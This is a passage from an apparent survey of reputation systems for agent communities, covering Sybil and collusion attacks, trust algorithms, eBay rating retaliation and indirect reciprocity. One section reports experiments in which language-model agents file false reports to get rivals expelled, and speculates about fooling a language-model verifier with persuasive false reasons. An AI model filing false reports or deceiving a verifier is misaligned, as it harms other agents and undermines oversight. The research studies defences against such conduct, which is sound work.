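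A coalition needed fewer good uploads to spread decoys when it divided the work. Some members acted as spies, sharing only good files and earning real endorsements, and gave all their own endorsements to partners that shared only decoys. The coalition then needed about 400 good uploads to achieve 5,000 decoy downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every member mixed good files with decoys. The spies are hard to expose because they give downloaders no reason to complain.

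Sybil attackers could also exploit the simulation's rule for newcomers. Newcomers start with a score of zero and would never be chosen if members went only by score, so the simulation gave members a 10% chance of choosing a source with a score of zero. An attacker can fill the zero-score group with throwaway accounts, serve one decoy from each and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making new identities harder to create, for example by requiring the solution to a puzzle that only a person can solve.

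The scores can also concentrate work when nobody attacks. In a test with 20 honest members who always downloaded from the highest-scoring source, one member was on course to serve almost every request it could answer. A different member dominated each run, so luck played a large part. Choosing sources in proportion to their scores solved most of the problem, and the busiest member then handled 8% of downloads.

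### Who chooses the pre-trusted members

Somebody has to write EigenTrust's list p. Kamvar and colleagues suggested listing very few members, such as the network's designers and first users, who have little motive to destroy what they built. They stressed that the list must not include any member of a coalition, but left the method of choosing members to later research. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that a system with such a list cannot count as fully distributed.

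The list of pre-trusted members is an obvious target for capture. In the four-agent example with a at 0.2, the coalition holds 26% of the trust when A is the only pre-trusted member. If A shares the list equally with C, the coalition's share rises to 63%. If C replaces A, the share rises to 100%, because no endorsement leads from the coalition back to the honest pair. An attacker therefore gains more from one or two places on a short list than from thousands of Sybils.

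Keeping the list of pre-trusted members secret offers some protection. Only the members themselves need to know they are on it, and in the simulations they rarely had the highest scores, so an outsider could not easily identify them. But whoever appointed them knows who they are, and a founder can sell an account or change sides. Electing the members is also difficult, because an attacker can create Sybil accounts to gain votes if each account has one, and weighting votes by score is circular when the scores come from the previous list.

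Members who calculated their own scores could lie about them, so the distributed version of EigenTrust has several other members compute each score. A hash function assigns them to the task, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Kamvar and colleagues estimated that a coalition making up more than 40% of the network could influence the results.

### Why a rule that treats all accounts alike fails

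A cleverer formula cannot replace the list if the formula is symmetric, meaning that its scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements and not on whose accounts they are. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof if it ever gives two members different scores. A function is Sybil-proof if an attacker cannot use extra accounts to match or overtake a member that used to rank above it.

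In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network. Suppose the attacker, V, ranks below an honest member, W. V opens one new account for every member of the community and has these accounts endorse one another exactly as the originals do. The network now consists of two identical halves with no links between them. Swapping the halves leaves the pattern of endorsements unchanged, so a symmetric function must give W and the copy of W the same score. V therefore controls an account that scores as high as W, without any new endorsement from an honest member.

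Copying a large network may be impractical, but the attacker does not always need to. The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric functions remain vulnerable even to attackers limited to one extra account. This version applies to PageRank, the formula Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links between them.

The endorsements alone don't distinguish the real half from the copy. The community needs outside knowledge about which accounts are real, and a pre-trusted list supplies it. If every pre-trusted member is in the real half, every copy ends up with a score of zero.

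### Trust from one agent's own viewpoint

An agent can also start from itself, since it at least knows which account is its own. *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu, 2008) begins with a customer and ten car dealers. However many dealers recommend a car, they cannot fool a customer who trusts none of them, but the recommendation counts if one of the dealers is the customer's brother. DeFigueiredo and colleagues proved that untrustworthy parties can exploit any reputation function that requires everyone to agree on a score, and that some functions that let each agent score others from its own position are safe from this. They consider it a fallacy that each agent has a single correct score, since the same person may deal honestly with one partner and not with another.

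One way to compute a personal score is maximum flow, in which each endorsement is like a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. An agent's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the viewer through all the pipes at once. If A endorses B at 5, B endorses C at 1, and C and D endorse each other at 1,000, then C and D each score 1 from A's viewpoint, because all trust from A has to pass through the link from B to C. Adding more Sybils behind C, or increasing the endorsements among them, cannot raise any of their scores above 1.

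This protects an agent's score but not its rank. Suppose A endorses V at 3 and W at 2, and V endorses W at 2. W scores 4, half of it through V, and ranks above V at 3. If V withdraws its endorsement, W falls to 2 and V ranks first with its own score unchanged. V's owner can also move the endorsement to a Sybil that nobody trusts, which adds nothing to W's score but makes the owner still appear to support W on the public record.

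PathRank, another rule in Loiseau's slides, protects both the score and the rank from manipulation. It ranks agents by the shortest route from the viewer, with stronger endorsements counting as shorter links. V can lengthen the shortest route to W by withdrawing an endorsement only if V lies on that route, in which case V is already closer to the viewer and ranks higher than W. A Sybil that only V endorses is farther from the viewer than V is.

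The drawback is that PathRank ignores every route except the shortest, so an agent with fifty independent endorsements may rank no higher than an agent with one of the same strength. In *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, Tang (2008) described a negative correlation between how well a rule resists manipulation and how much of the available information it uses. Tang proposed blending two rules and adjusting the weight between them, which lets a community choose a compromise but doesn't remove the conflict.

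Personal scores have other limits. A newcomer with no links has no starting point. Two agents may also reach different scores for a third, but a community needs one verdict to expel that agent.

### When many small scores add up

Maximum flow limits each Sybil's score but not the Sybils' combined score. If every agent with a score of 1 receives an hour of free service, an attacker with 1,000 such accounts receives 1,000 hours.

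Seuken and Parkes studied this problem in networks where agents work for one another and serve those with good scores. In 2011 they published a proof that an attacker can gain unlimited work relative to what it contributes under any scoring rule with three reasonable properties. The first is that a reported chain of work from the viewer to an agent gives that agent a positive score. The second is that an account with no links does not affect anyone else's score. The third is that renaming accounts other than the viewer's does not change the scores.

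Stannat and colleagues found that the proof wrongly treated the attack as requiring no work. The attacker first had to do real work for an honest agent, or no trust would have reached its Sybil. When that work is counted, the attack in the proof yields a finite gain for a nonzero amount of work. Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction.

The conclusion also holds if we add the assumption that adding Sybils alongside the first does not lower the first one's score. Suppose an attacker does ten hours of work for A, and 100 Sybils each claim to have done ten hours for the attacker. Under maximum flow, A gives each Sybil a score of 10, for a total of 1,000. If honest agents serve anyone with such a score, the attacker can keep adding Sybils and gain without limit from the same ten hours. In a similar attack, the Sybils form a chain, each claiming to have worked for the one before.

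Stannat and colleagues then proved that the total score of all the attacker's accounts stays within a fixed multiple of what it earned by real work if the rule meets five conditions:

- An agent has a positive score only if a path of reported work connects it to the viewer.
- Sybils side by side share no more than one of them would have had alone.
- The scores along a chain of Sybils add up to a finite total, however long the chain.
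- Several routes to an agent give it no more than the sum of what each would give separately.
- Trust passed along a route never exceeds the weakest link.

In the example, the 100 Sybils would have at most 10 points between them. Many rules based on a randomly moving visitor meet the second condition, because the visitor can be in only one place at a time.

The guarantee would still allow an attacker to gain 100 hours of work for every hour it contributed, though an attacker that wanted unlimited work would have to contribute without limit. The guarantee also applies to scores, which may be a poor guide to how much work an attacker receives. In personalised PageRank, which always restarts from the viewer, no score exceeds 1, but an attacker can obtain unlimited work by having two accounts endorse each other heavily. Honest workers can also lose trust. If ten of them all served the same client,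 they look like ten Sybils side by side and must share one agent's worth of trust.

In *Sybil-resistant trust mechanisms in distributed systems*, Otte (2016) modified maximum flow to reduce the damage from Sybil attacks. The resulting algorithm, NetFlow, limits how much trust can pass through any one agent. Otte tested it on data from the file-sharing program Tribler. Stannat and colleagues agree that the limit weakens Sybil attacks, but judge NetFlow poor at telling contributors from members who only consume.

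### Limiting Sybils by their links to honest members

Two protocols, SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), use a social network to decide which accounts to admit. They assume that an attacker can create any number of accounts but can form only a few relationships with honest people. Only a few links, called attack edges, then connect the attacker's fake accounts (Sybils) to honest people's accounts.

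In SybilGuard, each member randomly pairs its incoming links with outgoing ones and keeps the pairing fixed, so all routes that arrive over one link leave over the same outgoing link. A member accepts a newcomer if enough of the routes starting from itself cross routes starting from the newcomer. In a well-connected network of n honest members, routes of roughly √n × log n steps almost always cross. A Sybil's route can reach the honest members only over an attack edge, and because the pairings are fixed, all routes that enter over the same edge follow the same path from there. Each member on that path records only one account for each distance back along the route, so each attack edge can admit no more Sybils than there are steps in a route.

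SybilLimit uses many short routes instead of long ones and reduces the number of Sybils accepted per attack edge to the order of log n, or between 10 and 30 in a network of a million members. An attacker with five attack edges would get 50 to 150 Sybils accepted, whether it had created a thousand accounts or a million.

These limits hold only if attack edges are scarce. People on social networks often accept friend requests from strangers. In a job market where clients endorse any worker who completes a job, an attacker may need to do only one small job well to gain an attack edge.

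The protocols also assume that the honest members form one well-connected group. Viswanath and colleagues (2010) compared several of these defences and found that, despite their different methods, all ranked members by how closely connected they were to the member doing the checking. This amounts to detecting that member's community, and general-purpose community-detection algorithms did about as well.

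Suppose 20 of the 100 agents in the example community serve Portuguese-speaking clients, work mostly with one another and have two links to the other 80. A defence that uses only links cannot distinguish them from 20 Sybils with two attack edges. It will either accept the Sybils along with the group or reject both, which splits the community even when there is no attack. An attacker that knows which member does the checking can also place its links close to that member and appear to belong to the same group.

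The method can still help a human investigator decide which accounts to examine. On Tuenti, a Spanish social network, a ranking based on similar principles picked out 200,000 suspicious accounts. About 90% of them deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts users had reported. But a community without a manager lacks staff like Tuenti's, who could review a case before closing an account.

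### Collusion in the Maze network

Maze, a Chinese file-sharing system, provided a rare chance to look for collusion in a working network, because its operators kept complete logs. Members earned points by uploading files and spent them on downloads, and a transfer could earn the uploader more points than it took from the downloader. If an upload earns 1.5 points per megabyte and a download takes 1, two friends each gain half a point whenever they send each other a one-megabyte file.

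Lian and colleagues (2007) searched the logs and found members who transferred the same content repeatedly, pairs who traded mostly with each other, and groups of accounts on one machine. Some groups probably belonged to one principal and others to real friends, though transfer records alone are not always enough to tell which.

Lian and colleagues also tested how EigenTrust would have scored the members. It gave some apparent colluders high scores and some apparently honest members low ones. Both errors follow from how the method works. A colluder that also uploads popular files earns real endorsements and can pass that trust to its partners. Honest friends who exchange files only within their own circle receive little trust from outside, much like the 20 Portuguese-language agents. The exact error rates matter less, because the researchers had to infer who was colluding from the same logs.

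### When Sybil-proof rewards invite coalitions

A community may also pay members for useful links, but defending these payments against Sybils can conflict with its other aims. Pan and colleagues studied how to allocate a single item, such as the right to add the next block to a blockchain. They proved that a Sybil-proof rule must sell the item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid if it also treats bidders alike, always allocates the item and gives bidders no reason to lie about its value to them. The right then always goes to whoever values it most, which may be the same member every time, whereas a lottery would spread it among many members.

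Paying for referrals creates a conflict between stopping Sybils and stopping coalitions. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2020) models a client that asks its contacts for an answer. Those who don't have it pass the question on, and when someone answers, the client rewards the agents on the chain that led to the answer. Let x(j, n) be the reward for the agent in position j on a chain of n agents.

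An agent could pose as two links in the chain to collect two rewards. This never pays if

x(j, n) ≥ x(j, n+1) + x(j+1, n+1)

Three neighbouring agents could instead pose as one. This never pays if

x(j, n) ≤ x(j, n+2) + x(j+1, n+2) + x(j+2, n+2)

Applying the first condition to each term on its own right-hand side gives

x(j, n) ≥ x(j, n+2) + 2x(j+1, n+2) + x(j+2, n+2)

The middle agent's reward appears twice in this condition but only once in the condition against coalitions. Both conditions can hold only if that reward is zero or negative. So if the scheme pays everyone on the chain, it cannot resist both Sybils and coalitions of three.

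Zhang and colleagues also designed a scheme that resists Sybils and coalitions of two. With a top reward of $9 and one choice of its settings, it pays:

| Agents on the chain | Rewards, from first agent to answerer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $9 |
| 2 | $3, $6 | $9 |
| 3 | $1, $2, $4 | $7 |

One agent that poses as three receives $7 instead of $9, so it has no reason to create Sybils. Two agents receive $9 in total whether or not they pose as one. But three agents that pose as one receive $9 instead of $7 and can share the extra $2.

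The impossibility result applies to schemes that pay only the agents on the successful chain, set each reward by position and chain length alone, and give every agent on the chain a positive amount. It also assumes that the client cannot tell which accounts share an owner, and that three or more neighbouring agents can collude. A client willing to pay some agents nothing can resist both Sybils and coalitions of any size by paying one fixed sum to the first agent and another to the agent that answers. But the agents in between would then have no financial reason to pass the question on.

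## How standing is earned, spent and attacked over time

A score can mislead clients even when every rating behind it is genuine. Agents build good records so that clients will trust them with more work. An agent can keep earning from that trust, or exploit it by cheating a client who relied on the record.

### Small jobs first, then a large one

Suppose a bookkeeping agent completes 20 jobs worth $5 each and earns 20 ratings of 5. A client then pays it $2,000 in advance for another job, and the agent keeps the money without doing the work. The client rates it 1, but its average falls only to 4.81. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes this as a value-imbalance attack, which works when the change in a score doesn't depend on the value of the transaction.

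A community can respond by weighting each rating by the value of the job. The agent's score would then fall to 1.19, because the $2,000 job counts twenty times as much as all the others together. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) gives the example of a seller that was honest in five sales worth 700 each and cheated in a sixth worth 2,000. The sixth sale lowered the seller's standing more under weighting by value than it would have under equal weights. The lower score warns later clients, but the cheated client still loses its money. Weighting by value, like weighting by payments, favours owners who trade with themselves.

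A purely self-interested agent stays honest only if cheating would cost it more than it gains. If a good record brings in an extra $3 on each of the next 100 jobs, it is worth at most $300, and the agent will cheat whenever it can take more than that. A perfect score on $5 jobs therefore gives little assurance about a $2,000 job. Capping a job's value at what the agent stands to lose would help, but clients would have to estimate the agent's future income.

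Delays in publishing ratings increase the gain from cheating. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates markets of language-model buyers and sellers and includes a "reputation lag", in which ratings from round t become public only in round t + τ. If τ is 3 and an agent serves ten clients a round, it can cheat 30 clients before the first bad rating appears.

An agent that is about to leave has no future income to protect. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) cites Cabral and Hortaçsu's finding that eBay sellers receive more negative feedback just before they leave than over their careers as a whole. This fits the idea that sellers spend their reputations before they leave, but sellers whose business is already failing may also be more likely to leave.

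### Records built on easy work

An agent can also improve its record without cheating anyone by turning down hard jobs. Suppose agent A succeeds at 98% of easy jobs and 70% of hard ones, while agent B succeeds at 95% and 50%. A accepts 50 of each and has an overall success rate of 84%. B accepts only easy jobs and has a rate of 95%, so it ranks higher although A is better at both kinds of work. If clients choose by success rate, A will lose business until it refuses hard jobs too.

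Clients could limit comparisons between agents to jobs of the same kind. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists eleven ways in which tasks differ, including complexity, how serious a failure would be and how easy the result is to verify. But an agent with 20 ratings spread evenly over five levels of difficulty has only four at each level, and a few false ratings can distort a record that short. Somebody also has to grade the difficulty. A friendly client could describe an easy job as hard, and the agent would get credit for skill it had not shown.

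### Why reputations fade

Standards can also slip gradually. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under certain conditions an agent cannot keep a reputation for behaviour that goes against its own interest. They consider a game between one long-lived player and a series of opponents who each play once. Put in terms of a job market, the agent chooses between careful and careless work while the client chooses between a large and a small order. The payoffs, with the agent's first, are:

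| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Careless work | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Careless work always earns the agent one more point than careful work. A client that expects careless work places a small order, and both get 1 point. But clients think the agent might be a committed type, which works carefully whatever the payoffs. They see only whether the result is good or bad, and careful work produces good results more often. An ordinary agent can therefore work carefully for a time and pass for a committed one. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that an agent that is patient enough can average nearly 2 points this way.

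Cripps and colleagues showed that the pretence cannot last. Suppose clients stayed unsure of the agent's type forever. After a very long series of results, they could still be unsure only if ordinary and committed agents produced the same results. Clients would then expect careful work from either type, and they would learn almost nothing about the agent's type from a bad result. An ordinary agent could therefore be careless with almost no damage to its reputation. Once it was careless, its results would get worse, and clients would eventually learn its type.

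The proof makes three main assumptions:

- Every result is possible whatever the agent does, so one bad result never proves carelessness.
- Given enough results, clients can work out how the agent has been behaving.
- Clients have a single best response to the committed type, and an ordinary agent facing that response would do better by behaving differently.

The first assumption matters most for a community designing its own rules. If clients could see every careless job, a single lapse would expose the agent, and the fear of exposure could preserve its reputation indefinitely. Better checking can therefore sustain a reputation in a way that a longer record cannot.

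The theorem also assumes that everyone reasons correctly from the full public history. It gives no estimate of how long a reputation takes to fade, so an agent might retire before that happens. Reputations can also last if something keeps renewing clients' doubts about the agent's type, such as the possibility that the type changes over time. Cripps and colleagues recommend that models of long-run reputation include some such process.

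### Letting old ratings expire

A plain average has a similar weakness, because each new rating counts for less as the record grows. If an agent has 2,000 ratings with an average of 4.6, a rating of 1 lowers the average by less than 0.002. Giving less weight to old ratings keeps recent conduct important. One way is to update the score S after each new rating x by

S′ = λS + (1 − λ)x

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.95, a rating of 1 lowers a score of 4.6 by 0.18, however long the agent's career. This limits how long an agent can live off old work. It also allows an agent that has improved to recover without changing identities, and makes it easier for newcomers to catch up with established members.

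But past misconduct also fades from the score. With the decay factor λ at 0.95, a bad rating loses about nine tenths of its initial weight after 45 more jobs, so a patient agent can cheat, do 45 small jobs well and cheat again. Decay also makes false ratings more powerful. Raising a plain average of 2,000 ratings from 4 to 4.5 takes 2,000 false ratings of 5, while the same increase in a decaying score takes 14.

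Expiry also leaves less information about agents that trade rarely. eBay's detailed seller ratings, introduced in 2007, count only the last 12 months and are displayed only for sellers with at least ten ratings in that time. In Klein and colleagues' sample, about 30% of users had a displayed score a year after the system began. Many of the others had sold little, but they may have been just as honest as larger sellers.

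### Retaliatory ratings at eBay

All these scores depend on clients being willing to report bad work. Until 2007, eBay buyers and sellers rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating immediately. A seller could therefore wait for the buyer's rating and give the same one back. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Sellers typically took less than a day to answer a negative rating with another negative, and about three days to respond to a positive one.

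An eBay seller who answered a buyer's complaint with a negative rating may have had motives other than revenge. Future buyers could see the retaliation and might decide not to complain. The seller could also offer to have both ratings withdrawn, which eBay would do if both parties agreed.

Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of transactions in which both sides left ratings, but the threat of it probably silenced many more buyers. Two thirds of rated users had a perfect record. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. The estimate depends on assumptions about buyers who left no rating, but it suggests the published ratings were far too favourable.

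Bolton and colleagues compared two solutions in a laboratory market with 192 students. One kept both ratings sealed until the rating period ended. The other kept the old system but also let buyers rate the seller on a five-point scale, with the seller seeing only an average. A seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the old rules and about an 80% chance under either new rule. The extra buyer ratings raised the market's efficiency by 27%. Sealed ratings raised it by 16%, but that increase was not statistically significant. Sealing also reduced the share of buyers who left a rating from about 80% to 68%.

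eBay added the anonymous buyer ratings in 2007. Some buyers used them to hide their complaints. Of those who gave a seller the lowest detailed rating, about 15% also left a positive public one. Their caution made sense, because sellers answered 47% of the negative public ratings that came with such low marks with a negative of their own, but almost never retaliated when the public rating was positive.

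In May 2008, eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 users and found that sellers' average detailed rating rose by about 0.06 from 4.71. It rose by 0.09 among sellers who had been below the median and by 0.03 among the rest. Sellers did not leave eBay at a higher rate, so Klein and colleagues concluded that existing sellers had improved their service. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, also found an improvement, but attributed 49% to 77% of it to low-quality sellers losing market share, mostly by leaving.

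The rule suited eBay because buyers paid first and had fewer ways to cheat. In the 100-agent community, a client may refuse to pay for good work, and the rule would leave workers unable to warn one another. Sealed ratings, which stay hidden until both sides have submitted theirs or a deadline passes, may work better. When RentACoder, a marketplace for programmers, adopted them in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. An agent that expects a bad rating can still delay its publication until the deadline by withholding its own, which gives it more time to cheat others.

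### False reports that remove competitors

A report that can expel a rival is a stronger weapon than a bad rating. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested how language-model agents use this power in three simulated environments:

- In a social media market, each agent writes posts to promote a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer.
- In a chatbot competition, pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
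- In a fishery, agents share a lake whose fish regrow, but the stock collapses if they catch too many.

Each run lasts up to 15 rounds. The agents receive rules against behaviour such as deceptive advertising, harmful answers and overfishing. Any agent may report another for breaking these rules. If the system removes an agent, that agent earns nothing more.

Half the agents in each run were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code, and gave the good agents matching training on good advice and secure code. They made others with prompts of three strengths. The mildest told agents to win at all costs, the next hinted that they could use the enforcement system to remove competitors, and the strongest told them to remove competitors by filing false reports.

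The fine-tuned bad agents were not trained to misuse reports, and their instructions told them to follow the rules. They still filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents in the social media and chatbot environments. One reported a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives, since removing any competitor there frees up votes, even if it has broken no rule. In the fishery, where an agent benefits most from removing those that overfish, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved in much the same way.

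The exact rates are less certain. The language model that labelled reports as false missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violations that a stronger judge found, so some "false" reports were probably accurate. In the chatbot environment, the prompt also encouraged every agent to consider whether its last opponent had broken a rule. Both problems affected good and bad agents, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups.

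### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The simplest, Naive, removes any agent that another reports. In the social media and chatbot environments, fine-tuned bad agents caused it to remove good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, agents with the mildest prompt filed so many false reports that Naive removed most of the population within three rounds.

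Checked uses a small language model to verify each report before acting on it. The verifier reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason, and Checked removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. However, every report requires a verification, and a false reporter can try again in the next round.

Backfire adds a penalty by removing the reporter when the verifier rejects its report. This stops repeated false reports, but it punishes an honest agent that makes one mistake as severely as a habitual liar.

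RepVote keeps a record of each reporter's reliability instead. If the verifier has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the agent's reliability is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

In RepVote, a new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused, and the verifier examines the case once that score reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough. After one rejected report, the agent's reliability falls to 1/2, and it needs support from another reporter to trigger a check. RepVote never removes agents for filing false reports, but it gradually gives their reports less weight.

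EscRepVote works the same way but punishes each successive false report more heavily. Ye and Steinhardt designed it to prevent laundering, in which an agent does enough good to offset its bad conduct and keep an acceptable score.

### Laundering and the escalating penalty

Under RepVote, an agent that files one accurate report for every two false ones settles at a reliability of 1/3, and can go on lying without falling any lower. Counting each false report three times makes this harder:

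ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f)

An agent that is right half the time then has a reliability of 12/43, or 0.28, after ten accurate and ten false reports, and 102/403, or 0.253, after a hundred of each. As reports accumulate, the constants 2 and 3 matter less, and the score approaches 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The agent can keep filing false reports without its score falling below 0.25, as long as it matches each with an accurate one. Three such agents could together still trigger a check.

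EscRepVote charges 3 for the first false report, 6 for the second, 9 for the third and so on. After f false reports, the total is 3f(f + 1)/2, which replaces 3f in the formula. The agent that is right half the time now falls to 0.07 after ten reports of each kind and to 0.007 after a hundred. There is no resting point, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports while the credit for accurate ones grows only in proportion to their number. To keep a reliability of 2/3, an agent needs this many accurate reports:

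| False reports | RepVote | Threefold penalty | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |
| 20 | 40 | 120 | 1,260 |

An attacker can still build up standing and exploit it later, as the bookkeeping agent did with its $5 jobs. Sixty accurate reports offset four false ones under EscRepVote, compared with 30 under RepVote.

The same arithmetic works against honest agents that report often. If the verifier rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reliability is 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.38 after 400. Any agent that keeps making mistakes at a steady rate eventually loses its influence. The simulations were probably too short for this to matter much, but a permanent community would gradually stop listening to its most active members. The community could let old mistakes expire, but patient attackers would then regain their credit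 too.

### Which mechanism worked best

Ye and Steinhardt tested each mechanism against four kinds of bad agent in three environments, for a total of 12 settings. They measured how many bad agents it removed relative to good ones, on a scale where 1 is no better than removing agents at random and higher is better.

| Mechanism | Settings where it scored highest | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
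| Naive | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 2 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 5 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Naive did worse than chance in five settings. Backfire had the best score most often, and did best where prompts encouraged bad agents to abuse reports, because those agents filed many false reports and were removed for them. But its score of 0.72 against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment was the worst of all. Backfire removes good agents whenever they or the verifier make a mistake, and when bad agents file fewer false reports, it removes too few of them to make up for the good agents lost.

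EscRepVote was best in four of the 12 settings. Checked beat it in the social media and chatbot environments when bad agents had only the mildest prompt, and RepVote beat it clearly against fine-tuned agents in the fishery, by 7.65 to 4.47. Backfire was best in the other five settings and had a higher average across all 12, at 3.03 compared with EscRepVote's 2.76. But EscRepVote came first or second in 11 settings and never did badly, which matters to a community that doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect. It also needed less verification than Checked in eight settings.

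Small differences between these scores mean little, because each is an average of eight runs per setting. In a separate test with four runs, EscRepVote scored 3.40 in a setting where it had scored 2.76 in the main experiment.

The simulations also divide agents into good and bad, whereas a real agent might report honestly for months and lie only when a valuable contract is at stake. The set of agents is fixed, so nobody can return under a new identity with a fresh reliability of 2/3. Some bad agents sent messages asking others to report a rival, but Ye and Steinhardt did not test organised coalitions.

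The EscRepVote experiments did not include an attack on the verifier, a language model that reads the reporter's written reason. An attacker that learned to write persuasive false reasons could get a competitor removed, and EscRepVote would count the report as accurate and raise the attacker's reliability. The escalating penalty would not apply, because it covers only lies that the verifier detects.

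## Private opinions and the splitting of a community

Agents can read the same accurate record and still disagree about who deserves trust. Suppose a translator in the 100-agent community turns down a job from the importer. A member who thinks the importer is honest will consider the translator unreliable, while one who thinks the importer cheats will consider the translator sensible. If members act on these private opinions, their disagreements can multiply until the community no longer shares a view of anyone.

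### Judging an act by who received it

Indirect reciprocity means helping those who are known to have helped others. Researchers usually study it with a donation game, in which one agent, the donor, can give up an amount c to give another agent, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Everyone gains if everyone helps, but each donor keeps c by refusing, and the recipient may never get a chance to respond. Reputation gives donors a reason to help, because later donors can refuse an agent that refused others.

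Nowak and Sigmund proposed a simple version, image scoring, in 1998. An agent gains a point when it helps and loses one when it refuses, and donors help only agents whose score is high enough. But an agent loses a point for refusing whoever the recipient is. A translator that has helped three honest clients and refused four known cheats has a score of −1, so a donor that requires at least 0 will refuse it, and the translator would do better to keep serving cheats. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later models showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable if agents sometimes fail to help when they mean to.

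Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for rules that avoid this problem. They gave each agent a good or bad standing and let each verdict depend on the donor's action and both agents' standings. Eight rules, now known as the "leading eight", sustained cooperation and kept out free riders. All eight approve of helping a good agent, condemn refusing to help one, and let a good agent refuse to help a bad one without penalty. They differ in how they judge other conduct towards bad agents.

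Under stern judging, one of the eight, an agent becomes bad by helping a bad agent and good by refusing to help one. *Stern-Judging*, a simulation study from 2006, found that this rule came to dominate however the researchers set up the competition between groups. It attributes the rule's success to its clarity, since every encounter offers exactly one good move and one bad one.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone in the community holds the same opinion of each agent. Such agreement arises naturally when a central authority makes every judgement, as Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, but a decentralised community has no such authority.

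### How one disagreement becomes several

Suppose everyone uses stern judging, and the importer and a courier disagree only about the bookkeeper. The importer thinks it is bad and the courier thinks it is good. The translator then refuses to help the bookkeeper. The importer sees a justified refusal and rates the translator good, while the courier sees the mistreatment of a good agent and rates the translator bad. When a designer then helps the translator, the importer rates the designer good and the courier rates it bad, so they now disagree about three agents.

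Both observers saw the same acts correctly and applied the same rule. If the designer had refused the translator instead, the observers would still have disagreed, but with their verdicts swapped. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, unless one of them misreads the act.

Misreadings also create new disagreements. Suppose both observers see every act and each misreads 5% of them. Exactly one of them is then wrong about 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). If they disagree about a share d of the agents, then after every agent has acted once more they disagree about

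d′ = 0.905d + 0.095(1 − d)

If two observers start in full agreement, their rate of disagreement, d, reaches 9.5% after one round, 33% after five and 44% after ten. It approaches 50%, the level at which one observer's opinion of an agent gives no clue to the other's.

### What private opinions did to the leading eight

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated 50 agents that each kept a private list of who was good and who was bad. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Agents not involved in an interaction had a 90% chance of seeing it, and everyone misread 5% of what they saw. Hilbe and colleagues tested each of the leading eight rules separately, letting agents follow that rule, help everyone or help nobody. Agents tended to copy those that earned more. The middle columns below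 give the verdicts on which the rules differ.

| Rule | Good agent helps a bad one | Bad agent helps a bad one | Bad agent refuses a bad one | Share of time agents used the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
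| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50% |

L3 to L6 almost disappeared because they let agents that never help anyone earn a good reputation by refusing one another. In a population with equal numbers of rule-followers, unconditional helpers and unconditional refusers, the followers of these four rules rated between 31% and 50% of the refusers as good. The 50% figure is for stern judging, whose verdicts had become random. L8 survived half the time, but its followers ended up rating everyone bad and helped nobody.

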